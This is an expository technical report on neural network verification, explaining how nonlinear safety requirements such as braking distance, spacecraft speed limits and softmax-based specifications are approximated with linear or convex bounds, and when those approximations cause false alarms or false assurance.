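# What is lost when a safety requirement is linearized so a solver can handle it

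## What the solver accepts and where a requirement gets changed

Neural network verification seeks mathematical proof that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some range, whereas testing checks only a finite sample of inputs. Researchers have applied verification to networks that steer aircraft, control cars and classify images. The programs that carry it out are usually called *verifiers* or *solvers*.

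Most of these programs take requirements in the form of linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum of numbers with a constant. Few safety requirements start out in this form. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, and "do not mistake a tree for a car" contains no numbers. Engineers therefore replace the condition people care about, the *intended requirement*, with a linear condition, the *linearized requirement*. A proof of the linearized requirement supports the intended one only as far as the two agree.

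### The verification question

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form of the problem. The network is a function f from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. An input condition P selects the relevant inputs, and an output condition Q describes acceptable outputs. The requirement is that Q(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. The verifier searches for a *counterexample*, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If no such input exists, the network meets the requirement.

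VNN-LIB, the common format for the files that verifiers read, describes a counterexample instead of the requirement. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as the question of whether some input makes all the listed assertions true at once. "Satisfiable" therefore means that the requirement can be violated, and "unsatisfiable" means that it holds. Users have to negate the requirement by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, and negation swaps "and" with "or". If two outputs must both stay at or below 5, the file has to describe an input for which one output *or* the other exceeds 5. Someone who writes "and" there gets a much weaker guarantee without any warning.

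### Why linear conditions suit the solver

The preference for linear conditions comes from the structure of the networks. Each node in a network computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is linear in each of these two cases, called active and inactive. If the case is fixed for every ReLU, the whole network becomes one linear function. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k combinations of cases, so the graph of the function it computes consists of finitely many flat pieces.

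A small network from the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows how a solver exploits this. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden nodes that compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). The output y is the sum of the first two values minus the third, which works out to the larger of x1 and x2. Suppose x1 ranges from 0 to 2 and x2 from 1 to 3, and the requirement is y ≤ 2.5. Because x2 is always positive, the second node is always active and the third always inactive. Of eight combinations, two remain:

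- Where x1 ≥ x2, the network computes y = x1. The largest value of x1 in this region is 2, so there is no counterexample here.
- Where x1 ≤ x2, the network computes y = x2. The largest value is 3, for instance at x1 = 0 and x2 = 3, and that input is a counterexample.

Each case is a *linear program*, the task of maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, which the simplex method solves efficiently. This works only because the input range and the requirement are also linear. If the requirement includes a squared term, the network is still linear on each piece, but the problem on that piece is no longer a linear program.

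Verification is difficult because the network has so many linear pieces. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. The paper also proves that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Its algorithm extends simplex and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. In the experiments, it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

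Later verifiers mostly avoid exact case-by-case work with a *relaxation*, which replaces an exact relation with a larger, easier set of possibilities that contains it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The verifier writes the requirement as f(x) ≥ 0 and computes a number that f never falls below. If that number is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the answer is "unknown", and the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again.

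A verifier is *sound* if it never reports "safe" when the requirement given to it fails, and *complete* if it never reports "unsafe" or "unknown" when that requirement holds. The developers of the verifier PyRAT claim both properties for ReLU networks, given enough time, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Other tools lack one or the other. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer acknowledges that its "safe" verdicts are unsound.

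A solver whose method is sound in theory can also give wrong results because of errors in its code. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools on the main track. The counts range from 1 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, to 955 for Agate, an early prototype with a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. With solvers this capable, it matters a good deal whether the problem they are given matches the intended requirement.

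### What standard tools can read

In the competition, specifications consist of linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs, joined by "and" and "or". Inequalities joined by "and" define a region with flat sides, which is called a *polytope* if it is bounded. An "or" allows several such regions.

Verifiers that work with f(x) ≥ 0 need to reduce such a combination to a single number. For example, if a classifier picks the label with the largest of three outputs, and that label must be 1, the requirement is y1 − y2 ≥ 0 and y1 − y3 ≥ 0. The coefficients form a *specification matrix* with the rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Multiplying this matrix by the outputs gives the two margins, and both conditions hold exactly when the smaller margin is at least zero. So one can add the matrix to the network as an extra linear layer, follow it with a layer that takes the minimum, and use the verifier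 to prove that the final number never drops below zero. An "or" needs a maximum instead, so the final number for "(a ≥ 0 or b ≥ 0) and c ≥ 0" is min(max(a, b), c).

None of this changes the requirement. Bollig's small network computes a maximum using only ReLUs, and a minimum is the negative of the maximum of the negated inputs, so the enlarged network is still piecewise linear.

Support for nonlinear conditions is less settled. The grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 includes multiplication, so a user can now write speed times speed. But Roy and colleagues let solver developers adopt the format without supporting nonlinear arithmetic. Of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition, one has "non-linear" in its name, a cruise-control task with 50 of the 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN took the maximum score on every benchmark in that part of the competition, so at least some tools can handle nonlinear queries,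 though such queries are rare.

Another option is to move the nonlinear part of the requirement into the network. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark on electricity grids, where the requirement involves sines and cosines that the older format could not express. The benchmark's network has added layers that calculate how badly a predicted operating plan violates the physical constraints, so the specification file only needs a threshold. This keeps the requirement intact, but the verifier has to bound the sines and cosines and may return "unknown".

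Specification languages built on top of solvers do not always help. According to *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024), existing languages tend to offer fixed templates or restrict users to the logic that the underlying verifier already handles. Users then have to linearize the requirement themselves before writing it down, so there may be no written record of the intended requirement to compare with the linearized one.

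### Where the requirement changes

Given enough computing time, an engineer can keep every "or" in a requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input coded as 1 or 0. The exact condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each added "or" drastically increases the computation needed for verification, and twenty such inputs produce about a million combinations. The common shortcut is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows meaningless values such as 0.97, so a counterexample at 0.97 is no evidence against the system.

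**Curved boundaries can only be approximated.** A finite collection of flat-sided regions has a flat-sided boundary, so it can never match a curved one exactly, though more pieces shrink the gap. Suppose a network sets a car's speed v, in metres per second, from the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car stops in time if v² ≤ 10d. For distances between 10 and 40 metres, the straight line that joins the ends of this curve gives the linear condition v ≤ (d + 20)/3, which sets the speed limit up to 0.83 metres per second too low. Using two lines that meet on the curve at 25 metres reduces the largest error to about 0.33 metres per second.

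The physics around the network can also be changed to suit the solver. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, on the stability of a small drone, replaces the drone's equations of motion with a ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that only ReLUs remain. A proof about that system applies to the imitation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

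Some requirements have no formula to approximate, so a measurable substitute replaces them before anything is linearized, which changes their meaning and scope. Bollig notes that writing down when a picture shows a dog is incredibly hard, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the neural network. One can write down that small changes to a picture should not change its label, but that is a different requirement.

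A chatbot safety benchmark, also in the 2026 competition, makes a substitution of this kind. The intended requirement is roughly that a classifier should treat all sentences with the same meaning alike. Its proposers generated variations of each sentence, turned them into lists of 30 numbers and used a box around the results in place of the full set of paraphrases. The box surely contains points that correspond to no sentence, and it can also miss paraphrases that the generator never produced.

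A related problem is scope. An *open-loop property* concerns one run of the network, from input to output. A *closed-loop property*, such as "no collision", concerns how the network and the physical system act on each other over time. The properties in ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, are open-loop because they only restrict which turn advisory an aircraft network may issue in a given situation. One can sometimes prove a closed-loop property by building the vehicle's motion into the network and showing that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state, as the control benchmark cersyve does. Otherwise, getting from "acceptable advisory" to "no collision" requires a separate argument.

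According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a complete argument must prove that the network has the required numerical property, that this property guarantees the right behaviour in terms of real objects, and that this behaviour makes the whole system safe. A neural network verifier proves the first, and the engineer has to prove the other two.

### False alarms and false assurances

When the two requirements differ, a verdict on one can be wrong about the other in two ways:

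| | Intended requirement holds | Intended requirement fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver proves the linearized requirement** | correct assurance | false assurance |
| **Linearized requirement fails** | false alarm | correct alarm |

The braking example can produce either error. Under the condition v ≤ (d + 20)/3, a network that chooses 14 metres per second at 20 metres fails because the limit there is 13.3, even though the car would stop after 19.6 metres. If the network is safe everywhere else, this failure is a *false alarm*. The input is a *spurious counterexample*, meaning that the network breaks the linearized requirement there but not the original. The same network may have a real counterexample at another distance, so finding a spurious one does not show that the alarm is false.

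The line can instead touch the curve from above, as v ≤ (d + 22.5)/3 does. A network that chooses 20.5 metres per second at 40 metres meets this requirement at that distance, because the limit there is 20.8, but the car needs 42 metres to stop. If the network also stays under the line at every other distance, the solver will prove the linearized requirement and give *false assurance*. The two lines are parallel and less than one metre per second apart. The stricter one bounds a region inside the safe region (an inner approximation), and the looser one bounds a region that contains it (an outer approximation).

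No improvement in the solver would catch the second error, because a sound solver guarantees only the requirement it was given, and here it was given the wrong line. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that even this changes the problem, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs. Arithmetic can also cause a mismatch, since many solvers use exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds. Roy and colleagues now require users to permit this mismatch explicitly by declaring the numbers in a query as "real".

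The same errors affect *repair*, changing a trained network's weights so that it meets a stated requirement. A repair program that uses the stricter line would slow the car from 14 to 13.3 metres per second at 20 metres, although 14 was safe. With the looser line, it would not correct the unsafe speed of 20.5 metres per second at 40 metres.

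## Deciding on which side to err

The two braking lines are equally close to the curve, but only a proof about the stricter one, which sets lower speed limits, shows that the car will stop. Whether an approximation lies above or below the curve can therefore matter more than how close it is, and the safe side depends on where the curve appears in the requirement.

### The direction rule

Most requirements have the form "if the input is in A, the output is in B". The safe way to replace A and B with simpler sets is to enlarge A and shrink B. Suppose A′ contains A, B′ lies inside B, and the solver proves that every input in A′ gives an output in B′. Any input in A is also in A′, so its output is in B′ and therefore in B, which proves the original requirement.

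With a smaller A and a larger B, a proof may not carry over to the original requirement, because the solver ignores the inputs cut from A and accepts some outputs outside B. Every counterexample is real, however, since its input belongs to the original A and its output lies outside the original B. An engineer who can run the solver twice can look for a proof with the strict version and a counterexample with the loose one. If the strict version fails and the loose one passes, the answer is still unknown, and the engineer needs a closer approximation. Enlarging both sets, or shrinking both, is the worst choice, since in general neither proofs nor counterexamples carry over.

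### A speed limit for spacecraft

*Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission* (Chan and Mitra, 2017) introduced a benchmark in which a 500-kilogram spacecraft approaches another in orbit. Within 100 metres of the target, its speed must not exceed 5 centimetres per second. Speed is √(vx² + vy²), where vx and vy are the velocity components in the orbital plane, so the permitted velocities form a disk. Chan and Mitra replace this disk with a polygon. The thrust limit and the cone in which the spacecraft must stay lose nothing when linearized, because the limit applies to each direction separately and the cone is a triangle in the plane.

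This speed requirement involves two circles, one for distance and one for speed. The distance polygon should surround its circle because "within 100 metres" is condition A, and the speed polygon should fit inside its circle because "at most 5 centimetres per second" is condition B. Chan (2018), in *Design and Verification of a Safe Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous Maneuver*, draws them this way, so every truly unsafe state also counts as unsafe in the approximation. The 2017 paper is less clear, because Chan and Mitra write that they approximate the speed limit in the same way as the distance condition. If that meant a polygon outside both circles, it would be wrong for the speed.

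The benchmark later became part of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems. Chan and Mitra had reported that their controller met the requirements, but *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Althoff, Bak and colleagues, 2019) says a counterexample shows that the system cannot keep to the original limit. The competition therefore uses 5.5 centimetres per second, or 3.3 metres per minute. The report's remark does not explain the conflict with the earlier result, which could come from a polygon on the wrong side of the circle or from a difference between the models. The competition's nonlinear category still uses the relaxed limit, and three of its six tools reported results for the benchmark this year (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

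All tools in the 2019 linear category replaced the disk, which has a radius of 3.3 metres per minute, with a regular octagon whose corners lie on the circle, 45 degrees apart. The middle of each face is 22.5 degrees from the nearest corner, so it is 3.3 × cos 22.5° = 3.049 metres per minute from the centre. Each face gives one linear inequality, which limits the velocity perpendicular to that face to 3.049 metres per minute.

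The octagon excludes 10% of the permitted velocities. It consists of eight triangles, each with two sides of length r and an angle of 45° between them, so its area is 4r² sin 45°, or about 2.83r², compared with 3.14r² for the disk. A polygon of this kind with N sides keeps a share of the disk equal to N sin(360°/N)/(2π).

An octagon drawn around the disk has sides that touch it at 3.3 metres per minute and corners at 3.3/cos 22.5° = 3.57 metres per minute, so a solver that uses it can approve speeds up to 8.2% above the limit. The table gives this report's own calculations for other numbers of sides.

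| Sides | Polygon inside: permitted area lost | Polygon inside: largest cut in the speed limit | Polygon outside: largest excess speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 29% | 41% |
| 8 | 10% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| 16 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 400 | 0.004% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

For the spacecraft, relaxing the limit changed the requirement more than linearizing it did. The limit rose by 10%, from 3.0 to 3.3 metres per minute, while the octagon reduces it by at most 7.6%. The octagon's faces, at 3.049, are still outside the original disk of radius 3.0. A proof for the octagon would therefore establish the relaxed limit, but not the 3.0 limit that Chan and Mitra started with.

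Some tools can check the curved limit directly, without an octagon. The documentation of JuliaReach, an open-source toolbox, includes an example that computes the speed from interval bounds on each velocity component. However, the published code takes the square root of vx + vy without first squaring the two components. Velocities of 5 metres per minute in both directions would pass because the code would compute √10, or about 3.16, although the actual speed is about 7.07. The spacecraft may still respect the limit, but this check could miss a violation. Even without linearization, someone needs to compare the encoded requirement with the intended one.

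### Adding faces

Doubling the number of sides cuts the error to about a quarter, and in two dimensions the extra sides are fairly cheap. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, use 400 directions for a related docking problem. Their speed limit rises with distance from the target:

√(vx² + vy²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)

Here x and y give the position in metres, speeds are in metres per second, and n is an orbital constant equal to 0.001027 per second. Both sides of the inequality are nonlinear. Mandal and colleagues err on the safe side by overestimating the speed on the left and underestimating the distance on the right.

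Mandal and colleagues obtain both estimates by measuring how far a vector extends in each of N evenly spaced directions and taking the largest value. No direction can give more than the vector's true length, so this is an underestimate. The nearest direction is at most 180°/N away from the vector, so dividing by cos(180°/N) gives an overestimate. With eight directions and a fixed speed limit, the overestimate gives exactly the inner octagon above. With 400 directions, it exceeds the true speed by at most about 3 parts in 100,000. They can express the result with absolute values and maxima, which network verifiers handle easily, and symmetry reduces the number of directions needed from 400 to 101.

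They are less exact about the docking region. The original is a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres, which they replace with a square whose sides are 0.7 metres long. The square's corners are 0.495 metres from the centre, so it just fits inside the circle, and it covers 62% of the circle's area. A spacecraft that stops 0.4 metres from the target along one of the axes has docked under the original definition but not under the new one.

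When the vehicle must avoid an area, the polygon has to enclose it. B is then everything except the obstacle, so shrinking B means enlarging the obstacle. Chan and Mitra treat the target as a single point and surround it with a square whose corners are 0.1 metres away, which is fine for a point. If the target were a disk of radius 0.1 metres, the same square would leave part of it uncovered, because the square's sides are only 0.071 metres from the centre.

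### Adding dimensions

Box-shaped approximations get much worse when one curved limit involves many variables. The largest cube inside a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions has sides of length 2/√d. Its volume is (2/√d)^d, and dividing by the volume of the ball gives the share that remains:

| Dimensions | Share of the ball that the cube keeps | Largest excess if the cube is outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
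| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 216% |

In ten dimensions, the inner cube excludes nearly everything the requirement permits, and the corners of an outer cube are more than three times as far from the centre as the limit allows. Adding faces helps less than it does in the plane, because the number of faces needed for a given relative accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. The calculations in this paragraph are again original.

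The total number of variables matters less than the number in each curved limit. If ten variables form five separate pairs, each with its own circular limit, replacing each circle with an octagon inside it keeps 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the permitted set. Speed and distance limits usually involve only two or three variables, so they are much easier to approximate than a single limit on the combined size of ten.

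Volume is also a crude measure of the practical loss, because a controller that flies near the speed limit spends much of its time close to the region the octagon removes, while one that flies at half the limit never gets there. The loss also depends on direction. The spacecraft may fly at the full 3.3 metres per minute towards a corner of the octagon, but at no more than 3.049 straight towards a face. If most approaches come from one direction, it makes sense to turn the octagon so that a corner points that way.

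### When the same curve appears on both sides

The direction rule becomes awkward when A and B share a boundary, as in the common requirement that a system within its limits now will stay within them. For the spacecraft, A and B are then the same disk of permitted velocities. Applying the rule literally means assuming a velocity in the outer octagon and proving that the next one is in the inner octagon. A spacecraft moving at 3.57 metres per minute would have to slow to 3.3 or less an instant later, which no physical controller can achieve, however safe it is.

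In *Fit-LRP*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use the inner octagon in both places. They assume that the velocity is inside it and prove, for each of the eight faces, that the velocity cannot cross that face. This claim neither implies nor follows from the one about the disk. A spacecraft that turns at a constant 3.2 metres per minute keeps its velocity inside the disk, but that velocity leaves the octagon as its direction changes from a corner towards a face. The proof about the octagon also does not cover a spacecraft that starts at 3.2 metres per minute in the direction of a face.

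The octagon is still useful if the real goal is to keep the speed from exceeding 3.3 during the approach. It only has to lie inside the disk of allowed velocities and contain every velocity at which the spacecraft might enter close range. If the velocity starts in the octagon and can never leave it, the speed never exceeds 3.3. The proof about the octagon assumes that the velocity starts there, so the engineer has to check the entry velocities separately.

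Enlarging the octagon on the "if" side alone can quickly make the bounds too loose for a proof. The smallest box around it has corners at 4.3 metres per minute, well above any permitted speed. For the diagonal faces, Yarbrough and colleagues need an upper bound below zero. Their starting bound over the box is +23.1, which is too high. Over the exact region, using a method that the next section describes, it is −0.82, which completes the proof.

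Approximating a boundary between two controllers can also change how the system behaves. Chan and Mitra's spacecraft uses one controller beyond 100 metres and another within that distance, and their model approximates the switching circle with an octagon. An octagon around the circle has corners at 108 metres, so the modelled spacecraft could switch up to 8 metres too early, while an octagon inside the circle would make it switch too late. Neither is safe in general, because both change which controller is acting. One sound solution is to let either controller act in the band between an inner and an outer octagon and prove safety for every possible switch, although this gives the solver more cases to check. The version of the benchmark that Geretti and colleagues use switches at a straight line, which needs no approximation.

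Comparing distances over time raises a similar problem. To prove that a spacecraft has moved closer to its target, one would have to overestimate its later distance and underestimate its earlier one. Over short steps, the gap between the estimates can be larger than the progress. Mandal and colleagues instead use the *Manhattan distance* |x| + |y| at both times, which can disagree with the true distance about whether the spacecraft has moved closer. From (5, 0) to (3, 3), for example, the true distance from the origin falls from 5 to 4.24 while the Manhattan distance rises from 5 to 6. Moving from (3, 3) to (5, 0) reverses both changes.

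The substitution can still support a proof of docking, as long as the whole argument uses Manhattan distance. The true distance is never greater than the Manhattan distance, so a spacecraft whose Manhattan distance shrinks towards zero must reach its target. Mandal and colleagues proved one step of this argument, that either the Manhattan distance or the corresponding measure of speed decreases within 12 time steps. They left a second step for future work, which is to prove that a spacecraft moving towards the target keeps getting closer.

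They had first tried to avoid the approximation by using polar coordinates, in which distance is one of the variables. This made the requirement linear, but it made the equations of motion so nonlinear that the attempt failed.

### Straight lines for curved motion

The same choice of direction arises when a moving object speeds up or slows down. Starting from rest with constant acceleration a, it travels (a/2)t² in time t. A straight line can replace this curve over a short step from t₀ to t₁ = t₀ + h. One option is the *chord*, which joins the two ends of the curve. Another is the *tangent* at the midpoint, which touches the curve at m = t₀ + h/2. Subtracting gives:

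- chord − curve = (a/2)(t − t₀)(t₁ − t)
- curve − tangent = (a/2)(t − m)²

If a is positive, neither difference is negative within the step, so the chord lies above the curve and the tangent below it. The chord's error is largest in the middle of the step and the tangent's at the ends. In both cases t is h/2 away from where the line meets the curve, so the largest error is (a/2)(h/2)² = ah²/8. If a is negative, the chord lies below the curve and the tangent above it, and the largest error is |a|h²/8.

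When a is positive, the chord overestimates the distance travelled, so it is the safe replacement for a requirement that a vehicle travel *at most* some distance. The tangent is safe for a requirement that an aircraft climb *at least* some height. Halving the step cuts the largest error to a quarter. With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the error is up to 0.25 metres for one-second steps and up to 0.0625 metres for half-second steps.

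The formula also gives the largest error for the two braking lines. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is a parabola in v with a = 0.2. Between 10 and 20 metres per second, h is 10, so the largest error is 0.2 × 100/8 = 2.5 metres. The chord, which is the stricter line, requires up to 2.5 metres more stopping distance than the car needs, and the looser tangent requires up to 2.5 metres less.

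A line halfway between the chord and the tangent has a maximum error of ah²/16, half that of either. An engineer who fits a line to data by minimizing the error will get a similar line. But this line is above the curve in some places and below it in others, so neither a proof nor a counterexample based on it necessarily holds for the curve. To use the line safely, one has to shift it by its maximum error, which turns it back into the chord or the tangent.

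### What each error costs

**Erring on the strict side can reject a good controller.** A spacecraft approaching at 3.2 metres per minute in the direction of a face obeys the real limit but falls outside the octagon. Such a false alarm can waste an engineer's time or lead to a needlessly slow controller. Covering 100 metres takes 30.3 minutes at a constant 3.3 metres per minute and 32.8 minutes at 3.049, a delay of two and a half minutes. For a car that must merge into traffic or an aircraft that must climb, too much caution could create a hazard that the speed or distance requirement would not capture.

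Adding faces or shortening the steps recovers some of the lost region. Engineers can also train the controller to reach a target well inside the region that the solver will check. Mandal and colleagues trained theirs to come within 0.25 metres of the target, although the verification square extends at least 0.35 metres in every direction. If a strict check still fails, engineers can test any counterexample against the original formula.

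**Erring on the loose side can approve a bad controller.** With the outer octagon, a spacecraft could arrive at 3.57 metres per minute with a valid proof of the linearized requirement. Its kinetic energy would be 17% higher than at the limit, since energy grows with the square of speed. The solver returns no counterexample, so the engineer has no prompt to look again, as with the unsafe cruise controller discussed below, which passed its check. A loose approximation is acceptable for finding failures, but as the basis for approval it needs a margin at least as large as its worst error. To guarantee the limit of 3.3 metres per minute with an octagon drawn around a disk, the disk's radius can be at most 3.049.

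## Replacing a nonlinear requirement with linear or convex bounds

In the examples so far, an engineer draws the octagon or the braking line by hand before the solver runs. Some tools instead accept the curved formula and compute linear bounds for it themselves. These bounds can be just as crude, but a tool that still has the original formula can tighten them wherever a proof fails. The error in a hand-drawn line stays the same however long the solver runs.

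### Boxes, lines and pieces

The simplest bound is an enclosing box, which keeps only the range of each variable. Suppose the braking requirement is again v² ≤ 10d, for distances between 10 and 40 metres, and the network computes v = (d + 17)/3. Its speed rises from 9 to 19 metres per second, and v² − 10d never exceeds −19, so the car always stops in time. A single box cannot prove this because it includes the top speed at the shortest distance, where v² is 361 and 10d is only 100, so the bound on the difference is +261. Splitting the distance range into ten equal parts, with a box for each, is just enough for a proof. With nine parts, the first box still fails.

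A linear bound keeps the link between speed v and distance d. Between two speeds l and u, the curve v² lies on or below its chord, (l + u)v − lu. For speeds from 9 to 19, the chord is 28v − 171. Under the network's rule, 10d = 30v − 170, so v² − 10d is at most −2v − 1. This is at most −19 over the whole range, so one chord replaces the ten boxes.

For speeds from 10 to 20, the chord turns the requirement into 30v − 200 ≤ 10d, or v ≤ (d + 20)/3, which is the stricter braking line again. The result of a check can depend on whether an engineer wrote this line in the specification file or a tool derived it from v². At 14 metres per second and 20 metres, the chord puts v² at 220, above the permitted 200, so the check fails at first in both cases. The tool can then split the speed range at 15. The chord for the lower half is 25v − 150, which equals 200 at this speed, so the check passes. A solver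 that received only the line cannot tighten the bound this way, so it reports a violation.

The tool's error is *slack*, a gap between a quantity and its bound, which more computation can reduce. But the requirement itself has changed in the engineer's file.

A union of polytopes can exactly describe a region that has flat sides but also dents or holes, such as the area around a square obstacle. The solver solves a separate problem for each polytope, and the worst result is the result for the whole region. The table compares this method with the others.

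| Method | What it keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosing box | The range of each variable | Loses the links between variables, so a proof may need many splits |
| Union of polytopes | Any flat-sided region, including one with a hole | One problem per polytope |
| Piecewise linear bounds | The shape of each curve, to within a chosen error | More yes/no variables as the number of segments grows |
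| Convex relaxation | Links between several variables at once | Fills in dents and holes, and can need a slower solver |

### Bounding one curve at a time

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses piecewise linear bounds to verify networks that control moving systems. Its algorithm breaks a formula into functions of one variable. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes a square, a logarithm and a sine, joined by addition and subtraction. The algorithm then encloses each function's curve between two chains of line segments, made of chords and tangents like those in the previous section.

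The algorithm places the breakpoints to minimize the area between the chain and the curve. For a chain of chords, the slope of the curve at each breakpoint then equals the slope of the line between the two neighbouring breakpoints. On v² the breakpoints are evenly spaced, so two chords between 10 and 20 meet at 15. The algorithm then moves the two chains slightly apart to allow for rounding errors.

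The bounds enclose everything the real system can do, so a proof that uses them also holds for the original formulas, but a counterexample may be something the real system can't do. In these experiments, only the equations of motion were nonlinear. The requirements were already linear (for instance, a pendulum's angle had to stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 time steps). The method would enclose a nonlinear requirement in bounds in the same way.

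Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%. Each extra segment adds yes/no variables, but the solving time depended much more on the ones from the network. They also tried dReal, a solver that works on nonlinear formulas directly. On a problem with a rolling cart, dReal took 12,655 seconds and OVERT took 79. On the pendulum, dReal reached its 12-hour limit without an answer, while OVERT took 77 seconds.

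The quickest way to follow a system over time is to put a box around the possible states after each step and start the next step from that box. For both pendulum networks, these boxes grew too loose to prove the requirement. OVERT proved it by treating up to ten steps as one problem before drawing a new box. For the larger network, this took just under 12 minutes, while drawing a box after every step took less than 4.

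Products are harder to bound because they have two variables. OVERT shifts both variables to make them positive and then rewrites xy as exp(log x + log y), so it must bound three curves instead of one product. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, OvertPoly, which can bound products with *McCormick envelopes*. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives xy ≥ ay + bx − ab, a linear lower bound. The other combinations of upper and lower limits give one more lower bound and two upper bounds.

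If x and y each range from 0 to 1, multiplying their ranges shows only that xy is between 0 and 1. At x = y = 0.5, where xy is 0.25, the McCormick bounds narrow this to between 0 and 0.5. Their largest error is the product of the widths of the two ranges divided by four, so halving both ranges cuts the error to a quarter of its size. On a model of a car, Akinwande and colleagues found that these bounds made the computed set of possible states 56% smaller after five steps and took about 20% more computing time.

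OvertPoly is usually faster than OVERT but looser. It verified the full car problem in 66 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for OVERT, but its final set was about 60% larger. On an aircraft model with six variables, OVERT exceeded a three-hour limit when it treated three steps as one problem. OvertPoly stayed under the limit at 20 steps, but its sets were then several orders of magnitude larger than OVERT's.

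### Relaxing the requirement itself

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) had earlier applied relaxation to the requirement in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. They write the requirement as F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the network's input and y is its output. Each pair of an allowed input and an output within the network's range gives a point (x, y, z), where z = F(x, y). They call a requirement *convex-relaxable* if an efficient procedure can produce a closed, bounded convex set that contains all these points. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points.

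The verifier also relaxes the network, then finds the largest z that satisfies all the relaxed conditions. If this maximum is below zero, no real point has a positive z, and the requirement holds. If the maximum is positive, it may occur at a point that only the relaxation allows, so the verifier returns "unknown".

The definition sets no limit on how much space the relaxation may add. In a toy example from Qin and colleagues, x² − y² ≤ 4, the convex set is a box around the true one. Whether the method will prove a convex-relaxable requirement in practice therefore depends on the bounds for the particular formula.

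**The exponential.** Classifiers usually produce a raw score for each label and turn the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which divides e raised to each score by the sum of all these exponentials. Suppose that each wrong label j has a distance d_j from the true one, and that the expected distance must not exceed a threshold ε. This is a condition on a fraction, but the denominator is always positive, so one can multiply by it without losing anything:

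Σ (d_j − ε) exp(y_j) ≤ 0

Only the exponentials are still nonlinear, and Qin and colleagues bound each one from above with a chord and from below with tangents. By the direction rule, the verifier has to overestimate the exponentials of labels farther away than ε, because their coefficients are positive, and underestimate those of the true label and its close neighbours, because their coefficients are negative.

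The chord is more accurate when the verifier can bound the scores more tightly. If a score lies between −1 and 1, the chord at 0 is 1.54, which is 54% higher than the true value, e⁰ = 1. If the score lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the chord is only 0.5% too high there.

For quadratic requirements, Qin and colleagues introduce a new variable for every product of two inputs or outputs, which makes the requirement linear in the new variables. McCormick envelopes bound the variables for products of different quantities, and the variable for each square must lie between the square's curve and its chord. A further condition ties all the products together but takes more computation to enforce. In one comparison, adding this condition let them prove the requirement for 0.9% more of the test points at small input ranges and 4.8% more at larger ones.

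### Three requirements and a bracket

Qin and colleagues tested three requirements that are not linear in the network's output:

- **Energy.** A network predicts the state of a swinging pendulum 0.1 seconds ahead. Friction slows the pendulum, so its predicted energy must not exceed its current energy. Energy includes the square of the angular velocity.
- **Semantic distance.** An image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, must keep the expected distance between its label and the true one at or below 0.23. The distances come from WordNet, a database of word meanings.
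- **Sum of digits.** A network reads two handwritten digits, and the expected error in their sum must be at most 1. This involves products of softmax probabilities.

They drew a small box around each test example and asked whether the requirement held everywhere inside it. For images, a radius of 6/255 means each pixel may change by up to 6 of 255 brightness levels. This is a stand-in for realistic variation, which a later section examines.

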